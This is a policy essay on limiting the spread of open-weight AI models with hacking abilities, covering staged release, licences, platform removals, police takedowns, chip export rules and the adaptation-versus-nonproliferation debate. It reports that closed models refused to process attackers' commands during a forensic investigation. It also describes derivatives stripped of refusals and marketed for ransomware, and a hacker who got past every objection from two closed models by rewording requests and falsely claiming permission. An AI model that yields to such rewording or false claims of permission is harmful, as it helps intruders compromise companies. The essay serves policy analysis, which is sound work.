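Z.ai gave security partners two weeks of access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws. In October, Moonshot similarly offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before releasing the weights.

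Such a delay lets a developer see what people do with the model while the developer can still close accounts or reconsider releasing the weights. But two weeks is very little time for repairs. Maintainers in Project Glasswing took two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw, so Z.ai's partners had time for roughly one round of fixes before everyone else got the model.

A developer could also release only part of a model and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody can use the model without the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues point out that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and that the constant traffic between the user's computer and the server slows the model down. Encrypting the model so that it works only with the developer's help would prevent such reconstruction, but existing methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3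 has thousands of times as many.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes release in tiers, where a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model only after showing that it can manage the risks. This would be a sensible standard for developers who accept it. But one company can currently publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release, as the paper notes, so what everyone can download depends on the least careful developer.

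Licences do even less to stop somebody who intends harm. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a safety review only from organisations with a yearly turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. These are the customers the police could find most easily. The condition probably does more to protect Z.ai's business from large cloud companies than to keep the public safe from criminals.

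### What websites and police can remove

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had unrestricted models on the site in November, including another altered GLM-5.3. Another uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive hacking and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and kept the others.

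A consistent policy would be hard to write. The existing policy bans models designed for attacks, but removing refusals doesn't show what a model is for, and an uploader can avoid a ban on advertising by changing the description. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says this only turns a model into an "answering machine" and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

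Deleting a model from a popular site would not stop a skilled attacker, who can alter the original weights or find a copy elsewhere, but it would hinder people who can only use a finished product. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, distinguishes between criminals being able to remove safeguards themselves and models without safeguards being distributed to everyone. Deletion would be useful against hacking and fraud, where many unskilled attackers can do a lot of damage together, but less so against a catastrophe that needs only one capable person.

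Police can also shut down the servers that criminals depend on. In June 2026 the international police effort Operation Endgame took down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that spread malicious software through fake updates. But criminals often rebuild. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, lists earlier targets that returned:

| Criminal service | Back after |
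|---|---|
| SystemBC | Within three months |
| Bumblebee | About five months |
| DanaBot | Within six months |

Uren still thinks these operations are worthwhile because they delay criminals and make them trust one another less. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. The operations work best against groups that want money, since those groups have to stay in business. The threat of prison may not deter someone who wants only destruction and is willing to die.

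The same operations show that the law can give defenders wider powers. Dutch police removed malicious code from 14,971 websites belonging to other people, and a Canadian court allowed the country's intelligence service to delete a network of malicious programs from Canadian devices. One objection to LeCun's good AIs is that they can't lawfully enter a stranger's computer, and these operations partly answer it. But each operation needed legal authority in one country, and an agent copying itself across borders would not have to wait for such authority.

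### Chips, rented processors and stolen weights

Computing power looks like a better point of control because chips are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. Chinese laboratories had been able to use American chips abroad without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

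Although the rule isn't aimed at malicious individuals, it could delay the models they download, because the strongest open-weight models come from China. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to such data centres entirely. If open-weight models came from one developer and were two months behind on the day of release, they would be five months behind on average with a new model every six months, and eight months behind with one a year. The three extra months would help defenders, but they would disappear if another developer filled the gap.

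Chip rules restrict running a model much less than training one. GLM-5.3 needs only about five processors, too few for any company that rents them out to be able to flag a customer as suspicious, and identity checks stop only people who don't have a false identity. Limits on computing power would be more useful against someone who wants to run hundreds of agents at once.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Constantin mentions that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Reuters reported that China proposed in October to ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools that find flaws automatically. Such a ban would be hard to reconcile with publishing weights, because people abroad can download them immediately.

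Guarding the weights of closed models works even against people with bad intentions, because it doesn't rely on their goodwill. It stops a group that could run a frontier model but couldn't train one, though it does nothing against a state that trains its own. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, so a company has a lot to protect. The benefit is also temporary if an open-weight model reaches the same level some months later, which makes the protection most valuable for models well ahead of anything people can download.

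### Defences that assume the model will spread

The measures that hold up best against a malicious developer strengthen society's defences rather than try to influence the AI. Once a software flaw is patched, no one can exploit it, even with an unrestricted frontier model. In 2026, the second *Singapore Consensus* made society's ability to withstand harm a separate area of research, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It calls for AI tools that favour defenders, faster patching, and worldwide screening of DNA orders.

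AI made the investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face much faster, but it did not prevent the break-in. The company's system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. According to *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026), agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. By then the attacking agents had spent a weekend collecting passwords and moving between the company's systems.

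DNA screening could stop an attacker earlier. It remains useful even if somebody has trained an AI to design pathogens, because a design is harmless until someone makes it. But screening needs nearly every DNA manufacturer to take part. If 19 out of 20 screen their orders, an attacker only has to find the one that doesn't, and an AI could help with the search.

These defences cost money whether or not anyone attacks, and the people who benefit often aren't the people who pay. A DNA company that screens orders carefully loses time and perhaps customers, but everyone benefits. Free software has a similar problem because volunteers maintain much of the code that large companies use. Programmes such as Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, help but depend on a sponsor's continued interest.

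### Limit access or adapt to it?

People disagree about how much effort should go into stopping the spread. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that governments should treat dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear material. Governments would track advanced chips, guard the weights of the strongest models and require safeguards, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. For rival states, the paper relies on deterrence, since a state that tried to gain dominance through AI would have to expect others to sabotage its projects.

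In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues against trying to stop AI abilities from spreading. Uranium stays hard to obtain, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps getting cheaper. To keep that ability out of people's hands, governments would have to control ever smaller amounts of computing, and eventually watch ordinary users. Toner would rather use the time between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when it spreads to everyone, which she calls the adaptation buffer.

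In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues expect control over AI development to become less practical as the number of developers grows. They also object that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Their alternatives are to make a harmful use less likely, defend against it while it happens, or repair the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these could be a law against selling attack tools, a network that contains the intrusion, and working backups.

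In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" and called on organisations to prepare. Uren reads this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking AI away from criminals, and calls the attempt "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to plan for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

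His best evidence is a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Investigators learned the hacker's name because he carelessly edited his CV on a server he was using for attacks. The two closed models objected only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past every objection by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission. Restricting open-weight models would not have stopped him, since closed models with safeguards helped him even though he was so unskilled.

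This is persuasive about ordinary hacking but barely applies to pathogens, because society adapts to them more slowly. Software maintainers can patch an urgent flaw before open-weight models catch up, but developing a new vaccine takes longer, and a law covering DNA manufacturers in every country would probably take years. An adaptation buffer of a few months is therefore much more useful for software than for biology.

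Limiting access and adapting can also work together. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation in addition to controls, and without some control over frontier models there would be no buffer in which to adapt. The main disagreement is over controls on less advanced models that many people can already run. Toner's objection is strong for these models, because the controls become more intrusive every year while the ability they are meant to contain keeps spreading. But if one release could kill millions, even a few months of delay might be worth a good deal of intrusion, provided that people used the time to build defences.

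### The case for open release

Measures that limit access also reduce the real benefits of open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues could discover how refusals work only because they could look inside 13 models, and people who build tamper-resistant safeguards need weights to test them on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list research, access, transparency and reproducibility among the advantages. Outsiders can also check what a model can do instead of relying on the developer's word.

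Privacy is another reason. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen passwords in the evidence to another company. A hospital or a law firm may not be allowed to send its records to an outside server. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) advises security teams to have such a model ready in advance, since closed models had refused to process the attackers' commands. Boudier writes on Hugging Face's own site and the company profits from the advice, but Hugging Face did need the model to analyse the break-in.

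Open models also limit how much power a few companies have. If everyone depended on closed models, their developers could raise prices, exclude a country, or decide which questions people may ask. A government could pressure a handful of developers far more easily than thousands of users with their own copies. Strictly enforcing a ban on open weights would also require a good deal of surveillance, which raises Bengio's worry about giving a government the power to watch every citizen.

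The economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and another that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. They acknowledge that neither estimate is about AI models. Most of the gains from open AI models would presumably come from ordinary uses that don't need frontier hacking skills.

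Companies on both sides of the argument have a commercial interest in it. Three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make attacks much worse, and linked to his competitor's announcement. Companies that publish weights can still earn money. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own service after others start hosting its model. Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, sells the processors that many people need to run the models they download there.

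Some benefits of open weights would remain under tighter rules. Researchers could study the riskiest models under supervision, and most businesses would hardly notice if a model knew less about pathogens. But privacy and independence from the developer require that people have the weights themselves. Delays also set back defenders. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and if it had waited six months, Hugging Face would have had to investigate the July break-in with an older model.
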